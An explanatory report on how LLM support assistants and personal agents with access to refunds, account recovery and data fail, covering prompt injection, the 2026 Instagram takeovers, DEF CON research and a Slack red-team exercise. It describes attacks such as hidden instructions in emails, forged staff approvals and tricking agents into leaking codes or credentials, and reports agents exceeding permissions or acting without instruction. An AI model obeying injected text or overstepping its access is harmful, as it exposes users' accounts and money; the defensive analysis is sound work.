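# Failure modes of language model features granted access to sensitive functions in deployed services

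## What a language model feature with access to sensitive functions is

A language model feature is a part of a product in which a large language model, a program that generates text, answers users and can trigger actions in the service. A familiar example is the chat assistant on a shop's help page. Some of its actions are harmless, such as looking up opening hours. Others are sensitive functions, which are operations whose misuse harms someone, such as changing the recovery address on an account, moving money, disclosing private data or deleting records. The deployer is the organisation that puts the feature into its service, and often it did not build the model. A shop may rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the shop still chooses which of its systems the assistant can reach.

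A wrong answer from a chatbot without access to sensitive functions can do damage only if someone acts on it. Once the deployer connects these functions, the model's text can trigger an action without a person having to carry it out.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's assistant that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The shop has connected the assistant to two functions, one that reads order records and one that pays refunds. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives similar examples of what a developer might connect, including reading account details and refunding a lost order.

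The model itself can do neither. It can only write a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments, and ordinary software then executes the request. The exchange runs like this:

1. The shop's application assembles a prompt, which is the full text the model works from. The prompt holds the deployer's instructions (tone, refund policy, when to hand over to a person), a description of each function, and the customer's message.
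2. The model returns a tool call for the lookup function, with the order number the customer gave.
3. The application runs the lookup in the shop's database. It usually logs in with a service account, a credential that belongs to the software and not to the customer.
4. The application sends everything back to the model: the instructions, the function descriptions, the customer's message, the earlier tool call and now the order record, along with any notes that a courier or customer has left in it.
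5. The model returns a second tool call, this time for the refund function, with an order number and an amount.
6. The application executes that call, and the payment processor moves the money.
7. The application passes the result back to the model, which writes the customer a sentence confirming the refund.

OpenAI summarises the loop in five steps and notes that it can repeat as often as the task requires. By default, the model's output determines whether a function is called, and a single response may contain zero, one or several calls. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same arrangement, in which the model's output determines when a call happens and the developer's code runs it.

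The model's text only proposes a refund, and no money moves until the application executes the call. Before executing it, the shop's code can reject the proposal, compare the amount with the order, or hold it for a member of staff. The deployer decides whether the code does any of this. OpenAI's main sample program, which fetches a horoscope, checks the function's name and then runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied. That is fine for a horoscope, but another sample in the same guide handles email the same way, taking the recipient and the body straight from the model's arguments. These samples exist to teach the mechanics and are not security designs, but a developer who copies the pattern for refunds has built a feature that issues whatever refund the model proposes.

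### One stream of text, and a different answer each time

By step 4 the prompt contains text from several sources: the shop's policy, the function descriptions, a message from a stranger, and a record that other people may have added to. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into. Even the function descriptions are text in the system message, which carries the deployer's instructions. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the deployer's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule.

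This makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if the attacker places it in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the notes field of an order. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that approves a CV because the candidate hid an instruction in it to do so. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses a wider definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP also counts an ordinary user's input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not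 intend. The narrower definition is more useful here because it keeps attacks separate from accidents.

Mixing commands with data is an old mistake. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller who could whistle the right tones could operate the switch. A new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database as data that is never run as a command.

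David C argues that a language model has no equivalent slot for data. A database engine executes commands and stores data as separate operations, so a developer can enforce the line between them, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to favour the deployer's instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes attacks succeed less often, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. On this view prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and a deployer should plan for the worst case, which is roughly that the attacker can directly use every function connected to the model. A different architecture could change this, but planning for the worst case seems right for a company connecting a refund function today.

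The same mechanism explains why a model can treat identical requests differently. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers can often turn the randomness down so that the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, tiny rounding differences in the provider's hardware can change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely, and one different token early on can lead to a different tool call.

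A short test can miss a failure that repeated attempts would expose. In a hypothetical but plausible case, an assistant refuses a certain improper refund 98% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it ten times has an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing no failure. Someone who tries fifty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

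Conventional software makes two checks before running a sensitive function. Authentication establishes who is making the request, for instance through a password and a code sent to a phone. Authorisation decides whether that person may have this action done to this account or record. In the refund case, authentication shows that the person typing holds a particular customer account, and authorisation shows that the order belongs to that account and qualifies for a refund.

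Authentication can fail while authorisation works, and vice versa. A customer who has signed in properly might request a refund using the number of a stranger's order, and a service that checks only the sign-in will pay it. If an impostor persuades the assistant that they are the account holder, every authorisation check passes, because the real holder would be entitled to the action. The Instagram account takeovers, which the next section describes, involved a failure to establish who was asking.

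A deployer can put either check in the prompt or in code outside the model. In the prompt, it can tell the model to refund only orders less than 30 days old. OpenAI recommends that deployers use their instructions to describe when and when not to use each function. Such an instruction makes a correct outcome more likely. The deployer can instead write a hard check, a rule that ordinary code outside the model enforces. The code that executes the refund call looks up the order date and rejects the call if the order is too old. This check gives the same result on every run, regardless of what the customer wrote or how the model interpreted it.

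Hard checks also have limits. Code that contains a wrong rule applies it every time, and a few lines of code can't judge whether a photograph shows a broken vase or whether a complaint is sincere. Deployers use language models because customers' requests are messy. One workable approach is to have the model interpret the request and the code enforce the limits. For example, the model identifies that the customer wants a refund for the vase, and the code checks whether this account can have that amount for that order.

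OpenAI's "strict mode" ensures only that a tool call matches the format the developer specified, so that an amount is a number and no required field is missing. A correctly formatted call can still refund the wrong person. OpenAI also advises that if the application already knows the order number, the developer should have the code supply it to the refund function instead of asking the model for it. OpenAI recommends this mainly to reduce the model's work, but it is also a more useful safeguard than strict mode. If the code takes the number from the customer's own signed-in order page, nothing typed in the chat can direct the refund to somebody else's order.

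### Excessive agency

The shop's choices about functions, credentials and approvals fall under what OWASP calls excessive agency, or giving a model feature more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output to cause damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". An injected instruction and a mistake by the model can produce the same tool call, and the damage depends on what the deployer has connected the model to.

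Excessive functionality means that the feature has functions it does not need for its job. In OWASP's example, a developer wants a model to read documents from a repository and installs a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means that a function's credential allows more than the function needs. An extension meant only to read data might log in to a database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records, so the database would accept a destructive command. Excessive autonomy means that the feature can take a high-impact action without an independent check, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

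The three overlap in practice, but another of OWASP's scenarios shows how they differ. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have stopped the leak, even if the model failed to recognise the attack. The developer could have chosen an extension with no function for sending mail, made the login to the mail service read-only, or required the user to press "send" on each message.

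OWASP says authorisation should happen in the systems that carry out the action, which should check every request against policy rather than rely on the model's judgement. It lists logging and rate limits lower in its advice, as ways to contain damage but not prevent it.

Practitioners have grown more worried about this. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, published in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for the rest. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advised assuming that the AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access and do, which is also the lesson of the mailbox case.

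### How far the access has spread

As of late 2026, two kinds of product with this access reach large numbers of people. One is the support assistant, which a company provides to its customers. OpenAI sells one called Presence. OpenAI works with each client to connect the agent to the client's systems, set permissions and policies, and test it. The agent then deals with customers by voice or chat.

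The other is the personal agent, which one user connects to accounts at many companies. Meta's version, Muse, browses the web, sends email and books travel. It became available in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that by 21 October more than 10 million people had set one up, a quarter of them used it daily, and the average purchase exceeded $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The 10 million counts everyone who created an agent, whether or not they let it spend money. But Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits in the first week, so spending was well above what the company had planned for.

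OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on 29 September. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement. At first they were available only on the Pro plan. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. They are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that a dot can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the United States can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT.

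A support assistant may hold a service account that reaches every customer's records at one company. A personal agent reaches only one person's accounts, but across many companies, and it may read email that anyone can send. The two kinds of product are also starting to interact. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot finds that a recently bought television has dropped in price and starts a refund request once the user approves. Osmonbekov reported that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The message that opens the refund walkthrough may soon come from another model as often as from a person.

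Whoever sends it, a request can fail at several points, which the following sections cover in roughly the order the request reaches them. The service has to establish who is asking. The action then runs under somebody's permissions, and if those exceed the user's own, the feature can become a confused deputy, a program with privileges that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. The records and messages the model reads may contain an attacker's instructions. The refund policy may exist only as a sentence in the prompt. The model may get the request wrong even when no attacker is involved. An approval step, a log or a backup may or may not catch the result. The remaining questions are about organisations: which of these failures recur in incident records, what deployers know when they grant the access, and how much of the trouble comes from deploying fast.

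## How the service checks who is asking

Most services authenticate a customer once, at sign-in, and treat later requests as coming from that customer. Someone who has forgotten a password or lost a phone can't sign in, so during account recovery the service needs other evidence of who they are. Impostors can't sign in either, so account recovery is an obvious target for them.

Services usually check who is asking by emailing a password reset link to the address already on the account. Opening the link shows that a person can read the mailbox it was sent to, which is decent evidence of identity only if the requester didn't choose that mailbox and it belongs to the account holder. In the spring of 2026, an AI support tool at Meta sent reset links to mailboxes that attackers had chosen, and the attackers used the links to get into thousands of Instagram accounts.

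### What happened at Instagram

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company was also changing account recovery more widely by better recognizing a user's usual devices and locations and offering an optional selfie video.

On 19 March 2026 Meta released the assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would help resolve account problems "from start to finish" and listed password resets among the actions it could take. Those actions came to Facebook first, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

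The attackers used High Touch Support, Meta's recovery tool for locked-out Instagram users. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the most detailed explanation of the failure. A user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have compared the address the user gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of "a bug in a separate code path", it did not do this properly and sent the link to the address the requester had supplied. The recipient could then set a new password and sign in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone.

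Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, dates the exploitation from 17 April to 31 May. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, more than six weeks after the exploitation began. By then instructions were circulating on Telegram, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Meta disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links it had issued. It then required the owners of potentially affected accounts to authenticate and choose new passwords.

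Isaac and Tan (2026) reported from internal Meta documents that attackers had taken over more than 3,500 accounts and changed their usernames (*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). Short usernames can sell for large sums, and the attackers claimed that the ones they had seized were worth over half a million dollars. Attackers also posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of a senior official in the US Space Force. Many reports counted the Obama White House's dormant account among those hijacked, but Meta disputes that attackers used this method there, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

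The harm to users' privacy is harder to establish. Intruders could have read direct messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, and reached Facebook and Threads accounts linked to the Instagram account. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information they had accessed, if any.

According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta staff agreed to pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and to leave every other product on. In its letter, Meta promised to repair the address check before any relaunch and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms. Leaving the other systems running was reasonable if the bug affected only one route into account recovery, but Meta was still carrying out the review that would establish whether it did.

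Reports of takeovers continued after Meta announced a fix on 1 June. Android Authority found many users saying the problem was continuing, and members of the Telegram groups claimed the method still worked. This is weak evidence that the fix failed. Meta was forcing thousands of people to change their passwords at the time, and an owner who is signed out and asked for a new password may well conclude that someone has stolen the account. The Telegram groups were also advertising stolen usernames, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

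### How many accounts

The usual figure for the number of people affected by the incident is 20,225, including 30 in Maine, which Meta reported to the Office of the Maine Attorney General (*Data Breach Notices*, 2026). Some coverage, such as ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), places all of them in the United States without citing a source.

The figure of 20,225 is more likely a worldwide total. Maine's form asks for the total number of people affected, without limiting it to Americans. Isaac and Tan found a similar figure of about 20,000 breached accounts in Meta's internal documents, and they also reported it without restricting it to one country. Maine and Nebraska together hold about 1% of the US population, so an American total of 20,225 would suggest roughly 200 affected users in the two states, but Meta reported 67.

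That calculation is only a hint, since two small states are not a random sample and thieves picked many accounts for their usernames. On its *Customer support* page, Meta describes its help for locked-out users as starting with cases in the United States and Canada, so a worldwide count could still consist largely of people in those two countries. The Maine and Nebraska filings give no breakdown.

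For its Nebraska figure of 37, Meta counted users who had no 2FA, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of these resets may have been owners recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek reported the same caution about the total.

However, the bound applies only to the dates Meta gives. Quartz (2026), citing the technology site 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. If anyone exploited it before 17 April, those accounts may be missing from the count. Isaac and Tan's figure of 34,000 affected accounts is probably higher because it includes accounts that attackers could not enter even after resetting the passwords.

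### A software bug or a persuaded chatbot

The first press reports gave a different explanation from Meta's. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers said they had asked the support chatbot to change the email address on someone else's account, and it did. Krebs on Security wrote that attackers had tricked the bot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told the site that chatbots can be persuaded in the same way as human support staff.

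If persuasion was the cause, Meta could write stricter instructions, train the model on examples of impostors, or have a second model screen each request. These changes might reduce the number of successful attacks, but an impostor who keeps trying may still get through, as in the refund example. Account recovery is harder still because an impostor and a locked-out owner can type exactly the same words. Even a stricter model could not tell them apart from the text alone, so the service needs other evidence, such as the address on file.

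Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that internal checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Meta had also told Nebraska that the tool "functioned as intended". If Meta's explanation is right, the fix is to repair the address comparison without changing the model.

Under either explanation, a working address comparison in the code would have prevented the leak. It would have rejected the unfamiliar address even if attackers had talked the model into cooperating. Without it, the link went to the wrong person even if the model behaved perfectly and passed along the address it received. Meta could therefore have fixed the leak without changing the model, and no change to the model could have fixed it reliably.

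Meta's letter is the better guide to the cause. A company lawyer wrote it to a state regulator, and it describes a specific fault that explains how the attackers could succeed without clever wording. Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than its AI product, and it has not published logs that would let anyone check. But the attackers' own description fits the letter. They say they simply asked a recovery tool to help recover an account, which is what it was built to do.

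The defence that the tool "functioned as intended" is narrow, because account holders depended on the whole service, including the separate code path that Meta had connected to the tool. The same bug in a web form would also have leaked accounts, so the failure did not need a language model. But the new tool added a route into password recovery, and Meta plans to repair the check at that "recovery entry point". Developers who put such a check at each entry point have to get it right every time they add one. If they put it in the function that sends the link, every request has to pass it, whether it comes from a form, a chatbot or a member of staff. OWASP gives essentially the same advice on authorisation.

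A human agent who can send a reset link to any address needs a check they cannot bypass, just as a language model does. The Next Web blamed the removal of people from the process, arguing that a human agent would have verified the requester first. That may be right, but the same article mentions that username thieves used to bribe telecom insiders to get control of victims' phone numbers.

### Where the reports conflict

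The sources disagree about what the tool sent and what it changed. In the attackers' video, as Krebs on Security described it, the assistant added a new email address to the account and then sent that address a one-time code. TechCrunch verified that the mailbox in the video had received a code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*. Meta's letter describes a reset link and does not mention a change to the account's email address.

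The difference affects the cleanup. A stray reset link gives its recipient one chance to get in, which Meta could block by cancelling the link. If someone has attached an address to the account, they may be able to reset the password again later, so Meta would also have to find and remove the address. The letter is the safer source for the cause, but the verified code suggests that the letter may not cover everything the tool did.

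The evidence on two-factor authentication (2FA) is clearer. According to Meta's letter, attackers could sign in only where the owner had not enabled it. The hackers who released the video also told others on Telegram that the method failed on accounts with 2FA. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) to say that attackers triggered password resets on these accounts but did not get into them. However, Tangermann wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026) that changing the email address allowed attackers to complete 2FA. The confusion may come from the emailed code, which looks like a second factor even though the attacker had chosen where it would go.

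A hard check elsewhere in the service protected the owners who had turned on 2FA. The recovery tool could give an attacker a new password, but signing in also required a second factor, which the tool could not issue.

### Verifying one identity and acting on another

In the Instagram case, receiving the link proved control of one mailbox, and the system then reset the password of an account unconnected to that mailbox. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, found similar mismatches in AI customer service agents and presented them at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the research earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws.

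Several of the flaws involved agents that answer email. Some could also edit a customer's profile, read billing statements or move money. An email can identify its sender in more than one place, and the mail system may verify one of these while the agent uses another to look up the customer. An attacker can then pass the check under their own identity and receive another customer's data. In a related flaw, the mail system and the customer database interpreted the same text differently, so the check verified the attacker but the database returned the victim's profile. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out that neither program was technically wrong.

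Authenticating a customer's mailbox does not establish that the customer asked for anything. Mail software sends some messages automatically, and the researchers showed that an agent could mistake one of these for an instruction from the account holder.

Some automated phone support systems identify callers by the number a call appears to come from, which a caller can fake. Others ask for personal details, such as a postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, and the researchers took over an account by guessing them. A limit on wrong answers would normally prevent this, but if the limit applies to each call or chat instead of the account, an attacker can keep guessing by starting a new one.

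These weaker channels matter because a deployer may connect them to the same functions as its website. Suppose a bank requires a password and a phone code before a customer can change a phone number online. It then adds an agent that can make the same change by email and recognises customers by the sender's address. An attacker can now avoid the website's checks by emailing the agent. Old support inboxes also had weak identity checks, but messages waited for an employee who might have asked questions, whereas an agent with access to the function can make the change at once.

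A service can also mistake a customer's text for a message from its own staff. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer's email contained text laid out like an earlier exchange with the support team. The support software displayed part of it as a staff message, and the agent treated that as approval for a $4,200 refund. The service needed to check who had written the approval, not who the customer was.

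Another flaw put the company's own accounts at risk. Many businesses use their support address to register with outside services, so login codes for those services arrive in the same inbox as customers' complaints. An agent that reads the inbox can read the codes too. The researchers showed how an attacker could get the agent to pass on a code, which would let the attacker impersonate the company rather than a customer.

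The bounties are good evidence that companies accepted at least some of these flaws as real. They are little evidence of how common the flaws are, since the write-up doesn't give the number of agents that withstood testing. Researchers demonstrated these flaws, whereas in the Instagram takeovers attackers harmed real account holders. Several of the techniques, such as faking caller numbers and forging senders, are much older than language models.

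### Tying a request to one account

The common remedy is to have ordinary code determine which account a conversation concerns, and to give the model no way to change it. When a customer signs in, the server creates a session, a record that links their later requests to one account. Every sensitive function should take the account number from that session. The model can still propose a new phone number, but its tool call has no field for the account, so mentioning someone else's username in the chat doesn't affect which record changes. OpenAI's advice to have code supply an order number it already has matters even more for the account number.

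Emails and phone calls usually arrive without a session. A deployer can let the agent answer general questions on these channels and direct anyone who wants a sensitive function to a sign-in page. If the agent must email private information, the code should send it to the address on file, whatever reply address the message contains. The code should also count failed attempts against the account across chat, email and phone.

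A similar rule would have made Meta's recovery tool safer. According to the letter, the system was supposed to reject any address that did not match the account. The tool therefore had no need to take an address from the requester, because the code could have sent the link to the one on file. The requester could not then have redirected the link, and the service would not have depended on a later comparison to catch a mismatched address.

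Some actions need stronger proof of identity than an existing session. Anyone who changes a recovery address may be able to reset the password later, so a thief who has a few minutes at an unlocked laptop could gain lasting control of the account. Before making the change, the code can require a fresh second factor or a passkey, a sign-in method that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or device PIN. It can also notify the old address so the owner can object.

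These checks work only if the code is correct. Meta's address comparison was meant to be a hard check, but it failed because of a bug. Still, a rule in code is much easier to test than a model's judgement. A tester can request a reset to an unrelated address through every entry point, and each request should fail.

When a personal agent signs in for its user, the session correctly identifies the account, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted each action the agent takes.

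### The cost to people who are locked out

Stricter account recovery also keeps out some rightful owners. Meta's users had trouble regaining their accounts long before the assistant arrived. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024) describes people who lost accounts to thieves and could not get a reply from the company. According to the letter, New York's office received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023.

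Easier recovery therefore has value. In December 2025, Meta reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year. This is a relative increase, for example from 30% to 40%, and Meta did not give the starting rate. The increase came before the assistant's wide release, so other changes to recovery probably account for most of it.

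A stricter check can lock out many more owners than the number of thefts it prevents. Suppose a service receives 100,000 recovery requests a month, 1,000 of them from impostors. A lenient check that accepts 95% of owners and 20% of impostors locks out 4,950 owners and gives impostors access to 200 accounts. A strict check that accepts 80% of owners and 1% of impostors locks out 19,800 owners and gives impostors access to 10 accounts. The strict check prevents 190 thefts but locks out another 14,850 owners. Whether that is worth it depends on what a thief could do with an account and whether owners have another way to regain access.

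Restoring Meta's missing comparison sacrifices much less, because the company never meant the tool to send links to unfamiliar addresses. The harder cases are people who no longer control any address on the account. Some have lost an old work mailbox, and others had their account taken over earlier by a thief who replaced the address. In the second case, a strict match sends the reset link to the thief.

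A service can keep an account's old email address valid for a while after a change, so that the previous owner can reverse it. It can also delay the change, using code that notifies the old address and waits a few days for an objection. An honest user who has lost the old mailbox then spends those days without the account, which is a nuisance for most people and expensive for someone who runs a shop on Instagram.

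Other evidence of identity can shorten the wait, but it can also fail. A person with a new phone has no device that the service recognizes. Location is weak evidence because a requester can appear to be somewhere else. Meta's optional selfie video helps people who have lost access to both their phone and their email. But according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), attackers reportedly used faked video of the account holders to get past additional checks.

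For the cases that remain, a service can have trained staff review several kinds of evidence together, such as identity documents, payment records and the account's history. This is slow and costs far more per case than a chatbot. Some people who lost Instagram accounts in 2026 told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

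## Whose permissions the model's actions use

A support assistant can identify a customer correctly and still show them someone else's order, because the order database usually checks the permissions of the assistant's login rather than the customer's. That login may allow far more than the customer could do alone, and a customer who can steer the assistant can use those extra permissions.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

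This problem is called the confused deputy, after a short paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output to it. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.

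The company's billing records were in the same directory, SYSX. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the compiler's output was correct until Tymshare granted the new permission. Making the compiler refuse all files in other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and making it refuse the billing file by name would have protected only that file. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file.

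Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

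### The same roles in a support assistant

In a shop's support assistant, the model and the software that executes its tool calls correspond to the compiler, the service account to the permission to write in SYSX, and the order number in the chat to the file name. The database, like Tymshare's operating system, checks only that the service account can read orders. A customer who supplies a stranger's order number therefore gets the stranger's record, even though nobody stole a password and every program worked as written.

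*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who cannot open the human resources database and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for its administrative tasks, so if it runs the query, the employee gets around the restriction.

A model is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler because anyone whose text the model reads can influence what it does. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting their actions with ordinary code. Hardy's remedy fits that advice if the code holds the capability and the model cannot swap it for another.

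### One order lookup under three logins

Suppose a shop with 500,000 customers uses a ready-made connector to link its assistant to its order system. One customer, Ana, signs in and asks where her parcel is. The assistant only needs to read orders, but the connector can also search all orders and edit customer details. A wrong tool call can do anything that both the connector and its login allow.

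The shop could give the connector a shared service account, with one key that works for every customer's records. It could instead have the connector log in with Ana's full credentials, so that the order system gives it the same access Ana has on the website. Or the shop's code could issue a short-lived token once Ana has signed in, a signed statement that whoever presents it can read Ana's orders, and do nothing else, for the next five minutes.

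| Wrong tool call | Shared service account | Ana's full credentials | Token for reading Ana's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the wrong one of Ana's orders | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reads a stranger's order | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Searches all customers' orders | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Changes Ana's delivery address | Succeeds if the account can edit | Succeeds | Fails |
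| Changes a stranger's delivery address | Succeeds if the account can edit | Fails | Fails |

The table applies when the order system enforces each login's limits and the shop has added no other check. The shop could narrow the token further, to a single order, which would also prevent the mistake in the first row.

Full credentials look fairly safe here because Ana is a customer. If she worked in the support department and could open every order, an assistant using her login could reach as many records as the service account. OWASP recommends running each action in the user's context with the minimum privileges necessary. It suggests OAuth, a standard that lets people grant an application limited access without giving it their password.

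A shop can also keep the service account and add a filter to each function, so that a lookup returns only the signed-in customer's orders. This works as long as nobody forgets a filter, but an omission exposes other customers' records without producing an error. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of places to forget one grows with the number of functions multiplied by the number of database tables, so with 20 functions and 30 tables there could be 600. It recommends enforcing the filter in the database itself or, failing that, in one module that every query must pass through.

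### When the permission check passes

Baig and colleagues also tested a common compromise, in which the model specifies an account and ordinary code checks whether the user has access to it. In their test, the user had access to data from three hotels but was working on one, and the researchers recorded whether the agent retrieved data from another.

In 41 trials, the user's message gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of their trials. The other models requested the data in all 26 of theirs, and the code supplied it every time because the user had access to that hotel. The check worked as designed, but it covered everything the user was permitted to access and did not take the current task into account.

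Whether these 26 cases count as leaks is debatable, since a manager of three hotels might well want to compare them. The same check also passed when the request came from an attacker's text, which some of the models obeyed. One wrong call can therefore reach everything the user can reach, which for someone who manages fifty hotels includes all fifty.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an instruction in the prompt never to retrieve another hotel's data. No leaks occurred in 33 trials, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%. The second was to take the hotel number from the session, as a service should do with account numbers. The function could then no longer return another hotel's data, but in 12 of 56 trials agents got the data by another route, because the test setup had left the session's record of its hotel unprotected. A signed token is meant to prevent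 this, since the agent can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

### Two assistants in Slack

In the DEF CON 34 presentation *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Rodney Beede described a month-long red-team exercise (an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses) on two assistants. Employees were using both at work, whereas the hotel agents ran in a test. The assistants worked inside the messaging service Slack and were connected to systems such as email, Jira, GitHub and Zoom. One handled IT and security questions, and the other helped software developers.

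The assistants ran actions under service accounts with excessive privileges instead of the permissions of the employee who asked, so an employee who was not allowed to do something directly could have an assistant do it. This is almost the same problem Hardy described.

They also leaked employees' Gmail and Zoom data to colleagues in shared threads. A thread can include people with different permissions, so even a correctly authorised lookup can expose data to the wrong person. If the assistant fetches an employee's email to answer their question, the contents may still be in its prompt when a colleague asks the next question. A token that limits the lookup does not control who sees the result. The software also has to keep each person's data separate, or check that everyone in the thread can see it before the assistant replies.

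The third finding was that an assistant still had access after employees disconnected their GitHub accounts from it. Beede's abstract does not give the cause. The software might have kept a working copy of the token, or it might have switched to a shared account that disconnecting did not affect. In either case, employees would have wrongly believed that they had ended the assistant's access. An expiry time limits this problem because a five-minute token stops working even if the revocation fails.

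The red team also got an assistant to reveal part of a service account's credentials and to post a phishing message in a channel for all staff. Employees would have received that message from a tool they were used to trusting. Two assistants are weak evidence of how common such flaws are, and the abstract gives no success rates. But these were working products, and their over-privileged accounts were a setup choice that better models alone would not have corrected.

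### Personal agents with a customer's bank password

Unlike a feature that uses a shared service account, a personal agent that logs in with its user's password can reach only that user's account, but it can do almost anything there that the user can.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Bank executives feared what the agents might do, especially those that could move funds. Sources also told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the user.

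A password doesn't limit an agent to the task the customer requested. A customer may want an agent to add up last month's grocery spending, but the same login also lets the agent pay a new recipient. The bank has no record of what the customer asked for. According to Mills, many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and one executive said it was hard to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had gained access some other way. Even when a password manager signs the agent in, as it can for OpenAI's dots, the bank receives an ordinary customer login.

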